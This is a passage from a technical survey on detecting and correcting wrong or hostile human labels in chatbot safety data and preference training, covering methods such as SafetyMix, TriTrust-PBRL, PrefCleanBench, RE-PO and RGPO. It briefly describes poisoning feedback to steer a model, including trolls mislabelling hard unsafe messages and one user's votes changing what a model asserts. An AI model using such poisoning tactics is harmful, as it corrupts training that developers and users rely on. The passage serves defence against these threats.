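Their benchmark, SafetyMix, trains a classifier to tell safe chat messages from unsafe ones. The messages are real. Crowd workers wrote them for an earlier dataset, half as ordinary messages and half as hard ones meant to fool a classifier, such as hostile remarks without any swearing. The users are simulated. Each contributes about ten messages and labels them, and a confusion matrix sets how often the labels are wrong:

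| Simulated user | Messages they write | Safe messages they mark unsafe | Unsafe messages they mark safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helper | Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| Troll | Ordinary | 80% | 80% |
| Master troll | Hard | 80% | 80% |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | 40% | 40% |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and hard | 0% | 100% |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and hard | 100% | 0% |
| Gaslight troll | Hard and always unsafe | none written | 100% |

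Each experiment used 200 training messages, half from helpers and half from one type of troll. Ju and colleagues tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages and averaged its error rates on safe and unsafe ones, so guessing would give an error of 50%.

With helpers only, the error was 4%. Ordinary trolls raised it to 31% and lazy ones to 16%. The classifier is affected by how many labels are wrong, whatever the users' motives. Ordinary trolls make 40% of the training set wrong. Lazy trolls pick 80% of their labels at random, but half of those are right by chance, so only 20% of the training set is wrong. By the earlier formula for close calls, 200 labels are roughly as useful as 8 correct ones with ordinary trolls and 70 with lazy trolls. Both kinds of error are random, given the correct label, so they should do far less harm in a much larger dataset with the same mix of users.

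### One label or a whole record

The main remedies all begin with cross-validation. The developer divides the training messages into several parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and uses it to label the remaining part. Repeating this for each part gives every message two labels, one from its user and one from a classifier trained without that user's label.

Example removal drops every message on which the two labels differ. User removal drops everything from a user whose labels differ from the classifier's too often. A combined method drops the worst users completely and, for everyone else, only the disputed messages. A softer version, PURR (per-user robust removal), gives each message the score

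α · (probability the classifier gives to the user's label) + (1 − α) · (average of that probability over the user's other messages),

and drops messages that score too low. Ju and colleagues tuned α and the threshold on a small validation set.

The classifier also makes mistakes, so a user's record over many labels is better evidence of whether they are a troll than any single label. Suppose the classifier is right 75% of the time. It then disagrees with 25% of a helper's labels and 65% of a troll's. A developer who discards every label it disagrees with therefore loses a quarter of the helpers' labels and keeps about a third of the trolls'. But a developer who rejects every user with at least five disagreements in ten labels rejects 91% of trolls and only 8% of helpers.

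*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) found that if 10% of votes on Chatbot Arena were careless, two of the three models it examined could move five places in the ranking. A single careless vote looks just like an honest disagreement, but a careless user may be noticeable once their votes together produce a strange ranking of the models.

These are the error rates in SafetyMix. Perfect removal uses the true labels to discard exactly the wrong ones.

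| Users mixed with helpers | Standard training | Example removal | User removal | User and example removal | PURR | Perfect removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
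| Unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

The combined method did best or tied for best against every type of troll except the last. User removal alone was disappointing, and did worse than example removal against ordinary trolls. Ju and colleagues think removing users is too severe, since even trolls get some labels right.

The combined method also discarded many correct labels. Against ordinary trolls, it removed 83% of the wrong labels, but only 54% of what it removed was wrong. If 80 of the 200 labels were wrong, it discarded about 120 messages, nearly half of them correctly labelled. It still cut the error from 31% to 12%. Losing correct labels is a small drawback when so many others are wrong. When every user is a helper, discarding labels only does harm, although the loss here was small, at about a point.

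Two other remedies worked less well against ordinary trolls. Flipping disputed labels instead of dropping them gave an error of 23%. Soft bootstrapping, which trains the classifier on a blend of the user's label and its own current prediction, gave 24%.

### Hard messages that nobody labels correctly

No method worked against gaslight trolls, who write only hard, unsafe messages and mark them all as safe. The helpers in this experiment write only ordinary messages, so the training set contains no hard unsafe message with the right label.

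Cross-validation can't work here because whichever part the developer holds back, the rest still contains many hard unsafe messages marked safe. The classifier learns from them and labels the held-back ones safe too, so its predictions match the trolls' labels. Example removal found only 12% of the wrong labels, and 71% of the examples it removed were correctly labeled. Soft bootstrapping had the same 21% error as standard training.

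User removal discarded 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages and none of the helpers', yet the error rose from 21% to 38%. Ju and colleagues don't explain the increase, but they suggest more generally that the methods struggle because the messages are hard and the wrong labels all err in the same direction.

The true damage is probably worse than 21%, because all 1,000 test messages are ordinary ones and nobody measured the classifier's error on hard ones. Even removing all the trolls' labels would leave the classifier with no examples of hard unsafe text, so someone other than the trolls would have to label such messages correctly.

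Users can introduce systematic error into feedback data without conspiring to do so. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real case from chat logs in which a user talked a model into a harmful reply and then responded with approval. People who seek out such replies are likely to be the ones who rate them.

### A check on real conversations

Ju and colleagues also tested their approach on messages that members of the public had typed to BlenderBot 3. Three crowd workers judged each of 527 messages from 81 conversations, and the researchers tried to predict which messages the workers would call bad. They used a ready-made safety classifier and compared scoring each message by itself with PURR, which also takes the user's other messages into account. PURR was more accurate over a range of settings.

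This confirms that people who send one bad message tend to send others. It doesn't show that their feedback is bad, because these users hadn't labelled anything.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) later used real votes in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, training a reward model on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from BlenderBot 3's users. Its accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.0% when they first removed users who disagreed too often with a cross-validated model. This gain was modest compared with those in SafetyMix. A reward model trained on a quarter as many labels from crowd workers reached 88.8%, but it had an advantage because the test labels also came from crowd workers.

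### When trolls are the majority

Cross-validation also relies on helpers influencing the classifier more than trolls do. If trolls are more numerous and agree with each other, the classifier learns to match their feedback and flags the helpers. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) borrows a solution from essay grading, where strict and lenient graders share the work and a statistical model corrects for differences in strictness.

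Several users label each message. Latent class analysis, here the same as the Dawid–Skene model, then sorts the messages into two clusters. The method needs no language model, so it takes little compute. It also keeps the trolls' labels, which are still informative if they are reliably wrong.

In Ilagan's simulations, 50 users labelled 200 messages, with five users per message and 20 messages per user on average. Either 50% or 90% of the users were trolls. Diligent trolls gave the wrong label 80% or 95% of the time, and lazy trolls gave a random label at the same rates. Helpers mislabelled 5% of their messages.

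Latent class analysis was very accurate when 90% of users were diligent trolls who gave the wrong label 95% of the time. With that mix of users, a majority vote of five would be right on only about 2% of messages. But when 90% of users were lazy trolls, latent class analysis did badly, and sometimes worse than a majority vote. With 45 of 50 users clicking almost at random, 58% of messages have no helper among their five users, so the labels on those messages contain hardly any information about the right answer.

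The clustering doesn't show which cluster is safe, for the same reason that the Dawid–Skene model has a mirror-image solution. Ilagan labels the larger cluster safe. The larger cluster was the safe one in the data, and it should be for any decent chatbot's replies, though perhaps not in every small batch. So the method relies on the chatbot instead of its users. This rule doesn't work for preference pairs, because the clusters should be about the same size if the two responses appear in random order.

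The method also needs at least twice as many messages as users, and every user must have used both labels, so a safe troll, who marks everything safe, has to be dropped before the analysis starts. The overlap is a heavier burden, because users must label each other's conversations, which raises privacy problems. Each user must also label about five times as many messages as cross-validation would need.

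Ilagan didn't have enough computing power to run the two methods side by side. The overlap could be worth it for gaslight trolls, since it shows their hard messages to other people, but how much it helps depends on whether those people recognise the messages as unsafe. Ilagan's helpers make mistakes 5% of the time on every kind of message, whereas real helpers' error rates surely vary with the kind of message.

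### Trust, ignore or invert

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do without the overlap. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, trains simulated robots on comparisons of short clips, and each annotator can label entirely different pairs. It gives annotator k a trust value αₖ, which can be negative:

P(k prefers A to B) = σ( αₖ · (r(A) − r(B)) ).

The reward model learns from the annotator's choices as given when the value is positive, ignores them when it is zero, and learns the opposite of them when it is negative.

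Training updates the trust values and the reward model together. Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B, and an annotator's trust is 0.5. The predicted chance that they choose A is σ(0.5), or 0.62. If they pick A, the update raises their trust in proportion to 0.38, and if they pick B, it lowers it in proportion to 0.62. An annotator who clicks at random picks each clip half the time, so their trust drifts down towards zero. If an annotator always picks the lower-scored clip, their trust falls below zero.

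This only works if the reward model already favors what people want. The reversed solution fits the data equally well here too, and a robot trained on it would learn the opposite of what people want. To choose between the two, Hosseini and colleagues start with all rewards at zero and equal trust in everyone, so the first update amounts to a pooled vote. The table shows how often simulated reward models reached the correct solution over 200 runs, compared with starting from large random rewards.

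| Annotators | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten annotators, the zero start succeeded in about 99% of runs whenever reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones, and random clickers had little effect. So TriTrust-PBRL needs an honest majority among the annotators who don't answer at random, whereas Ilagan could do without one by knowing which answer was more common.

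TriTrust-PBRL helped most when an annotator was hostile. With one adversary among four annotators, it trained a robot arm to sweep an object into a goal about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an arm trained on the true reward. A rival method that looks for suspicious comparisons one at a time succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and ordinary training stayed near zero. When the fourth annotator chose at random instead, the gap between the methods narrowed and all of them learned something.

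A consistent adversary can be more useful than an annotator who clicks at random. With two reliable annotators and three random ones, a walking robot scored 263 after 500 comparisons. Replacing one of the random annotators with an adversary raised the score to 533. The same swap helped in three of the four mixtures where the researchers could test it, although the advantage had gone by 3,000 comparisons, and each score averages only five runs.

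The adversaries in the robot experiments reversed every preference. In a separate simulation, an adversary who reversed preferences only a quarter or half of the time ended up with trust near zero or slightly above it. A SafetyMix troll, who is wrong 80% of the time, should still end up with negative trust, but the experiments didn't test that rate.

Inverting users' feedback is risky when the users have different goals. Chhan and colleagues' method gave opposite weights to users who wanted a robot to run and users who wanted it to jump, though neither group was wrong. Hosseini and colleagues warn that negative trust could override a legitimate minority view in the same way. Inverting a dissenter's feedback is worse than ignoring it, because it trains the model to do what they object to.

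### How much this helps with a real crowd

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, used the same formula on real crowd work. In their larger dataset, 4,091 workers had made about 250,000 judgements about which of two faces looked older, and the correct answers came from the people's real ages. The researchers then added simulated spammers, who clicked at random, always chose the same side, or deliberately chose the wrong face, until they made up 44% of all workers. With these spammers present, methods that estimate each worker's reliability performed much better than those that don't.

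Before they added any spammers, though, their method ranked 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for a plain Bradley–Terry model, which treats all workers alike. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed gold questions, and telling the remaining workers apart apparently gains almost nothing. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of texts, the best method for estimating reliability gained two points. Such methods also need enough labels from each worker. In simulations, all the methods did worse as the researchers spread a fixed number of comparisons over more workers. Votes in a chat product are normally spread over many people.

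### What the simulated users leave out

Simulated trolls are easy to catch partly because they never try to hide. The rule of five disagreements in ten would catch only 15% of users who lie about one message in ten, not much more than the share of helpers it catches by mistake. A person with a single false claim to promote has no reason to lie about anything else. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that one ordinary user's votes can change what a 7-billion-parameter model asserts, so a large crowd doesn't reliably dilute a targeted attack.

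Real hostile users can still give honest feedback. Xu, Ju and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback in BlenderBot 3's hostile conversations was probably genuine. A person may insult a chatbot repeatedly but press thumbs-down only when its answer makes no sense. SafetyMix includes no such users, and a filter that removes people for hostile language would discard their votes.

SafetyMix's biggest omission may be well-meaning users who give wrong feedback. Its helpers are never wrong, but real users often thank an assistant for a failed attempt. Kongsilp (2026) simulated such users in *Learning through Discernment*. A small language model worked as an assistant by day and trained each night on the attempts that a second model, reading the users' reactions, had classed as successes. In an online shopping task, one version of the second model mistook polite thanks for approval. Three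 of the five assistants trained with that version collapsed after learning from failed attempts on the first night.

In a customer service task, the customers couldn't see whether the assistant had done what they asked. The second model read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures that the customer had thanked the assistant for. Kongsilp's customers are simulated too, so the 80% is weak evidence about real ones. But a filter based on users' records would not have helped, since these customers were sincere and any of them would have made the same mistake.

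## Tests of remedies: quality control, cleaning and noise-robust training

Developers can address bad labels while annotators are working, after the labels arrive, or during training. Researchers have tested remedies at all three stages, but mostly against random errors or the unknown mix of errors in public datasets. Mistakes that most annotators share have had far less attention, and some remedies can make them worse.

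### Checking annotators while they work

Suppose an annotator reads each pair carefully with probability η and picks at random otherwise. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use this model to compare two ways of estimating η. A company can ask an expert to judge some of the same pairs, or show the annotator some pairs twice. Either way, the two answers match with probability

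(1 + cη) / 2,

where c measures how much a match reveals about care. For repeated pairs, c is close to 1 if careful people nearly always repeat their choice. For an expert audit, c is the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½), where p and pₑ are the probabilities that a careful annotator and the expert prefer the first response. If both are 70%, c is only 0.16. Gold questions fit the same formula with c = 1, provided every careful person gets them right.

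| Check | c | Matches if always careful | Matches if always guessing | Standard error of η after 100 checks, if η is 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold question | 1 | 100% | 50% | 0.06 |
| Same pair again | 0.9 | 95% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Expert's choice on a close pair | 0.16 | 58% | 50% | 0.62 |

Expert audits do badly here because careful people often disagree about close pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that even an ideal audit would need 100 to 500 pairs per annotator on three of four real datasets. They point out that a company that could afford that could hire the experts to do the labelling.

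Repeating questions is cheaper, but the model covers only random guessing. People with a consistent bias still pass. For example, someone who always clicks the left-hand response will pass unless the company swaps the order. The model also assumes that careful people are as consistent on close pairs as on clear ones, which is doubtful given how often people contradicted themselves in the rating studies.

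Gold questions can test for more than guessing, but someone has to choose and answer them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold questions should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary work. Their method runs a reward model over unlabelled pairs and picks those with the largest score gaps, which human experts can then review. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched over 90% of the recorded preferences in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps. But a reward model can be confidently wrong, like the one from Anthropic that scored a polished falsehood above an admission of ignorance. Without expert review, such a pair could become a gold question with the wrong answer.

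The researchers tried their questions on 90 workers from Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants. Each worker judged which response was safer in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Half of the workers saw gold questions that looked like the others, while the rest saw ones that included an instruction such as "please select Response 2". Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both gold questions right.

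Workers who passed the ordinary-looking gold questions got 92.2% of the other seven pairs right, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. With the instructed questions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that the ordinary-looking questions identify good annotators better. However, the gap between those who passed and those who failed is only four points larger for the ordinary-looking questions, and with so few workers and questions, that difference has a standard error of at least five points. Two gold questions are also too few to judge a worker, since someone who always guesses passes both a quarter of the time.

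All the pairs had fairly clear answers, so the experiment mainly tested for inattention. It also offered everyone the bonus, so it can't show whether the bonus made anyone work harder.

The argument for bonuses is therefore still theoretical. Both papers model an annotator who weighs pay against effort. With a pass mark, the annotator does best by working just hard enough to pass fairly safely, and more checks allow them to aim closer to the mark. The company loses something by not being able to observe effort directly. With a pass mark, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. If pay instead rises steadily with the score, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the loss to about 42% of its original size with a pass mark and to 25% with steadily rising pay. Liu, Cai and colleagues add that a pass mark gives the company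 more control over how hard people work. Under either scheme, if the answer key is wrong, annotators are paid to make the same mistake.

### Removing doubtful labels

Cai and Li tested their method of filtering out inattentive users of a chat product, which scores each user by how often they prefer the response from the stronger of two models. They simulated 400 users who cast 50 votes each and whose only fault was random clicking, then dropped the fifth with the lowest attentiveness scores. With prompts from UltraFeedback, filtering raised the trained model's win rate over the original from 63% to 67% for one mix of users and from 58% to 64% for another. When the same model had written both responses, the scores did not separate attentive users from careless ones, and filtering had no effect. In that case, removing the users who were actually least attentive would have raised the win rate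 from 59% to 67%.

Most cleaning methods assess pairs instead of the people who labeled them. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 of these methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Five of the rules below come in two versions, one that removes doubtful pairs and one that swaps their chosen and rejected responses.

| When the method counts a pair as doubtful | Versions |
| --- | --- |
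| GPT-4o gives the rejected response a higher score | Remove, flip |
| Reward models trained on the same dataset give it one of the smallest score gaps | Remove, flip |
| More than half of six public reward models prefer the rejected response | Remove, flip |
| All six prefer the rejected response | Remove, flip |
| The prompt helps to predict the chosen response much more than the rejected one | Remove, flip |
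| The prompt makes the chosen response very easy to predict, or doesn't help at all | Remove |
| The prompt is simple | Remove |
| The prompt covers the same topics as prompts already selected | Remove |

Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets with each method. They trained Llama 3 8B on the original and cleaned versions, first to imitate the chosen responses and then with DPO. A reward model that had played no part in the cleaning scored the results, and GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to 200 prompts. These are some of the average reward scores:

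| Method | Anthropic's pairs | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six reward models, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
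| Keep only complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Across five rules and four datasets, removing scored higher than flipping in 16 of 20 comparisons. Flipping beat no cleaning in only three.

To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that the majority rule had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Both responses to such prompts tend to be generic or invented, so swapping the label doesn't help. Some of the other flagged labels were correct until they were flipped. Keeping only complex prompts also worked, even though that method doesn't use the labels, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from removing bad prompts.

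A majority vote of six reward models did better than GPT-4o alone on all four datasets. Yeh and Li suggest that when both responses are harmful, a single judge has to pick one and so keeps the pair about half the time, while a committee splits its votes and is more likely to remove it. But if the votes are close to random, the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than the single judge, because at least four of the six votes would go against the label only about 34% of the time.

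A better explanation is that the committee makes fewer mistakes. If each judge were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a single judge would flag 80% of the wrong labels and 20% of the right ones. A majority of six would flag 90% of the wrong labels and under 2% of the right ones. Real models share many errors, so the committee's advantage is smaller in practice. The comparison also changes the type of judge, since GPT-4o is a general-purpose model and the committee consists of specialised reward models.

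The results for the unanimous rule are hard to explain. The majority rule removes every pair that the unanimous rule removes, plus others. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the unanimous rule roughly halved the score, while the majority rule raised it by a third. Either the pairs that only the majority rule removes have a very large effect on the score, or results vary a lot between training runs.

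Removal by majority also improved the score in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm. It was less dependable across five base models, improving every score on Anthropic's pairs and PKU-SafeRLHF but only five of ten on the other two datasets.

PrefCleanBench tests cleaning methods on the errors already in its datasets. Nobody knows which labels are wrong, so the benchmark can't measure how many errors a method finds. Some of the errors also aren't human, because a language model labelled UltraFeedback, one of its datasets. People checked GPT-4o's verdicts on only 50 examples.

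Gao and colleagues added label errors themselves, so they knew exactly which labels were wrong. They found that filtering by confidence, which keeps the pairs whose labels look most certain, helped significantly against some types of noise. This makes sense when errors cluster on pairs with close scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people pick the worse response 38% of the time when the score gap is 0.5 but only 5% of the time when it is 3. If labels flip uniformly, clear pairs are mislabeled as often as close ones, so dropping close pairs doesn't lower the error rate.

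Stronger regularization didn't help. Raising β, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model, sometimes lowered the win rate. Increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, sometimes did too. Both methods weaken the effect of correct labels as well as wrong ones.

### What an AI judge puts back

When a method flips every label that a judge disputes, the cleaned dataset contains the judge's labels. Removing the disputed pairs instead leaves only those on which the annotator and the judge agree, but the judge's biases still affect which pairs remain.

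For example, a crowd labels 1,000 pairs and makes random errors on 20% of them. The better response is the longer one in half of the pairs. An AI judge is also right 80% of the time, but it favours length, so it is right on 95% of pairs when the better response is longer and on 65% when it is shorter. If the judge and the crowd err independently, cleaning has these effects:

| Data | Pairs left | Wrong labels | Pairs in which the longer response wins |
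| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before cleaning | 1,000 | 20% | 50% |
| Disputed pairs removed | 680 | 6% | 61% |
| Disputed labels flipped | 1,000 | 20% | 65% |

Flipping only adds a bias here. Removal gets rid of most errors, but leaves an error rate of 1% when the better response is longer and 12% when it is shorter. The length bonus in log-odds is 1.16, exactly the same as the judge's, because keeping only the pairs where the judge agrees with the crowd's label multiplies the odds of a correct label by the judge's odds. A reward model trained on the cleaned data will therefore learn a preference for length that the crowd did not have.

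A benchmark scored by AI judges may miss this or even reward it. Developers can check for it by comparing how often the longer, more confident or more flattering response wins before and after cleaning. A large shift is a reason to have people review the removed pairs.

Removing the labels that the judge disagrees with doesn't remove mistakes that the judge and the crowd share. Suppose both get the same 100 of the 1,000 pairs wrong, and another 100 crowd labels are wrong at random. If the judge is right on 80% of the other 900 pairs, this filter removes 80 of the random errors and 160 correct labels. All 100 shared mistakes remain, and their share of the data rises from 10% to 13%.

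### Correcting the loss for random flips

Noise-robust losses keep every pair but change how training uses its label. Let L(w, l) be the ordinary DPO loss when w is the recorded winner and l the recorded loser. A developer who thinks each label has a probability ε of being wrong can train on the expected loss:

(1 − ε)·L(w, l) + ε·L(l, w).

Label smoothing limits how strongly a policy can memorise one misclick. For a single pair, the smoothed loss is lowest when the policy's implied preference for the recorded winner is 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the score gap therefore stops growing at 2.20, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

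Smoothing shrinks preferences by the same formula as random flips, so it adds to their effect rather than reversing it. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a 90% preference falls to 74%, and smoothing with ε = 0.2 then lowers it to 64%.

The loss in *Provably Robust DPO* works in the opposite direction. If e is the share of flipped labels, the loss is

[(1 − e)·L(w, l) − e·L(l, w)] / (1 − 2e).

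To see that this is unbiased, suppose a careful annotator would choose A. The recorded label favours A with probability 1 − e and B with probability e, so the average loss is

{(1 − e)·[(1 − e)·L(A, B) − e·L(B, A)] + e·[(1 − e)·L(B, A) − e·L(A, B)]} / (1 − 2e).

The L(B, A) terms cancel, and L(A, B) is multiplied by (1 − e)² − e², which equals 1 − 2e. Dividing by 1 − 2e makes the average exactly L(A, B), the loss on the correct label.

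The correction makes individual losses more variable. At a score gap of 1 and with e = 0.2, the loss for the right label falls from 0.31 to −0.02, and the loss for the wrong label rises from 1.31 to 1.65. When 80% of labels are right, the corrected losses average 0.31, the same as the uncorrected loss for the right label, but training needs more data to average out the extra variation.

The developer also has to know e. If the developer's guess is g, the corrected loss turns an observed preference q into (q − g) / (1 − 2g). These are the results for a pair with a true preference of 90% and a true flip rate of 20%:

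| Guessed flip rate | Learned preference | Learned score gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (no correction) | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% (correct) | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 30% | no solution | grows without limit |

For a guess of 30%, the formula gives an impossible preference of 110%, and the average loss is 1.1·L(A, B) − 0.1·L(B, A). Since L(B, A) grows with the gap, training can always lower the loss by widening the gap. Guessing too low is safer because it only leaves some of the shrinkage in place.

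The same thing happens with a correct guess if each pair has only one label, as most do, because the corrected loss on a single label has no minimum either. The loss is right on average when a policy learns from many similar pairs, but a policy that can memorise individual pairs will keep widening the gap on all of them, including those with wrong labels.

Assuming one flip rate for the whole dataset also doesn't correct for uneven noise. In the earlier medical example, annotators flipped 30% of labels about doses and 10% of labels about tone. Correcting for the average rate of 20% gives a reward of 1.19 for the right dose and 1.61 for a friendly tone, so tone still counts for more. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues propose a loss in which the probability of a flip depends on the example.

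Correcting for label flips makes systematic errors worse. If annotators' shared taste for length leads them to choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time, correcting for a 20% flip rate raises the estimated preference to 67%.

On PrefCleanBench's four uncleaned datasets, models trained with the corrected loss always scored lower than models trained with ordinary DPO. This doesn't contradict the proof, since nobody knows those datasets' flip rates or whether their errors are random, but developers usually don't know these things about their own data either.

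### Learning reliability during training

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how reliable each annotator is while the policy trains, instead of guessing a single flip rate. It applies the EM algorithm from the Dawid–Skene model but uses the policy's own preferences as evidence about which labels are right, so it can be used even when each pair has only one label.

Each annotator starts with a reliability a, the probability that their label is right, of 0.9. Let P be the probability that the policy's current implied rewards give to the recorded choice. In the E-step, the method calculates the probability that the label is correct:

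w = a·P / [a·P + (1 − a)·(1 − P)].

In the M-step, it trains the policy on w·L(chosen, rejected) + (1 − w)·L(rejected, chosen), which is label smoothing with a different amount for each pair. It also moves each annotator's reliability towards the average w of their recent labels. If an annotator's reliability is 0.9 and their labels in the next batch have an average w of 0.74, it falls to about 0.88. The two steps repeat for every batch.

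The strength of an update, meaning the gradient with respect to the score gap, is 1 − P for ordinary DPO and w − P for RE-PO. With a reliability of 0.9, this gives:

| Policy's probability for the recorded choice | Probability that the label is right | Update with DPO | Update with RE-PO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 99% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 69% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
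| 5% | 32% | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.99 | 0.07 |

DPO's updates are largest for the labels that most contradict what the policy has learned, while RE-PO gives such labels little influence. Under RE-PO's formulas, w is always greater than P when the annotator's reliability is above one half, so a low w makes the update smaller but the update still favours the recorded choice. Cao and colleagues say that a low w flips the direction of training towards the true preference, but that can't happen at this level of reliability.

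RE-PO was tested on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares the tested model's responses with those of a reference model. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for response length. The training data, based on UltraFeedback, didn't identify annotators, so RE-PO treated all the labels as if they came from one person.

| Training method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
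| DPO | 28.5 | 40.8 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7 | 41.3 |
| Corrected DPO loss | 28.1 | 37.3 |
| Hölder-DPO, a loss that ignores extreme outliers | 30.1 | 39.3 |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5 | 44.1 |

RE-PO also improved three other training algorithms on both models, although label smoothing did better than RE-PO in two of those six cases.

The seven-point gain with Mistral depends on the settings. When Cao and colleagues changed the starting reliability or how fast it updates, the win rate was between 30.1% and 33.4%, which is 1.6 to 4.9 points above DPO. A test on MultiPref is more relevant to human errors because the dataset has labels from 227 identified people. On this dataset, RE-PO raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama.

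When Cao and colleagues also added random errors to copies of a dataset, RE-PO's reliability estimates closely followed the true rates. They proved that the estimates converge to the right values if the policy's preferences are perfectly calibrated, but warned that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to treat wrong labels as reliable.

### Giving more weight to agreement

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents RGPO, a method that needs several labels per pair. RGPO first fits a Dawid–Skene model with three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. It then drops the pairs that the model infers to be ties and uses the inferred winner for the rest.

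RGPO then weights each remaining pair by how far reliable annotators agree. An annotator's reliability is the average of the diagonal of their confusion matrix. Ignoring votes for a tie, the method adds up the reliability behind each response and converts the totals into shares. If the shares are P and 1 − P, the agreement score is

s = 1 + P·log₂P + (1 − P)·log₂(1 − P),

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The pair's DPO loss is multiplied by ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ controls how strongly agreement counts.

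With λ = 1 and equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote 0.64 and a 3–2 vote 0.51. The weight never falls below 0.5, so close votes still have a considerable effect.

On MultiPref, RGPO raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% with plain DPO to 38.3%. Most of that gain came from the inferred labels. The win rate was 37.5% with those labels but no agreement weights, and 35.8% with the weights but ordinary vote counting. The Dawid–Skene step also changed which pairs remained, raising the share of ties from 12% to 29%, so part of the benefit may come from dropping doubtful pairs, as in PrefCleanBench.

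Huang and colleagues compared RGPO with a simpler filter that dropped the pairs MultiPref's annotators said they were least confident about. The filter raised the win rate to only 36.1%, which suggests that inferring the labels helps more than just removing uncertain ones.

The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. On HelpSteer2, SimPO had made Llama worse, and RGPO raised its length-adjusted win rate from 28.6% to 40.3%. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated all labels in the same position on the list as one person's. They argue that these positions still capture real differences in how people score. Alternatively, RGPO's benefit may not depend much on knowing who gave each label.

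Both of RGPO's datasets contain real disagreement, but neither has a known set of wrong labels. The experiments can therefore show that training on agreed pairs improves scores from AI judges, but not that the agreed labels are right.

### When most annotators are wrong

Agreement is good evidence that a label is correct only if annotators make different mistakes. Suppose five equally reliable annotators label 1,000 pairs. They vote 5–0 on 600 pairs, but on 100 of those, all five were fooled by a dead link. They split 3–2 on the other 400, and the majority is right each time. RGPO's weights raise the dead-link pairs from 10% of the training signal to 12%. If the Dawid–Skene step also discards half of the split pairs as ties, the dead-link share rises to 14%.

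RE-PO has the same weakness. As the policy learns from the majority, it becomes confident that responses with links are better. Suppose one annotator does click the links and gives the right answer, but the policy now assigns that answer a probability of 5%. The earlier table shows that the label's update would be 0.27 instead of 0.95, the same as for a misclick. The annotator's estimated reliability then falls, which weakens their later labels too. As with the Dawid–Skene model, votes alone can't correct this.

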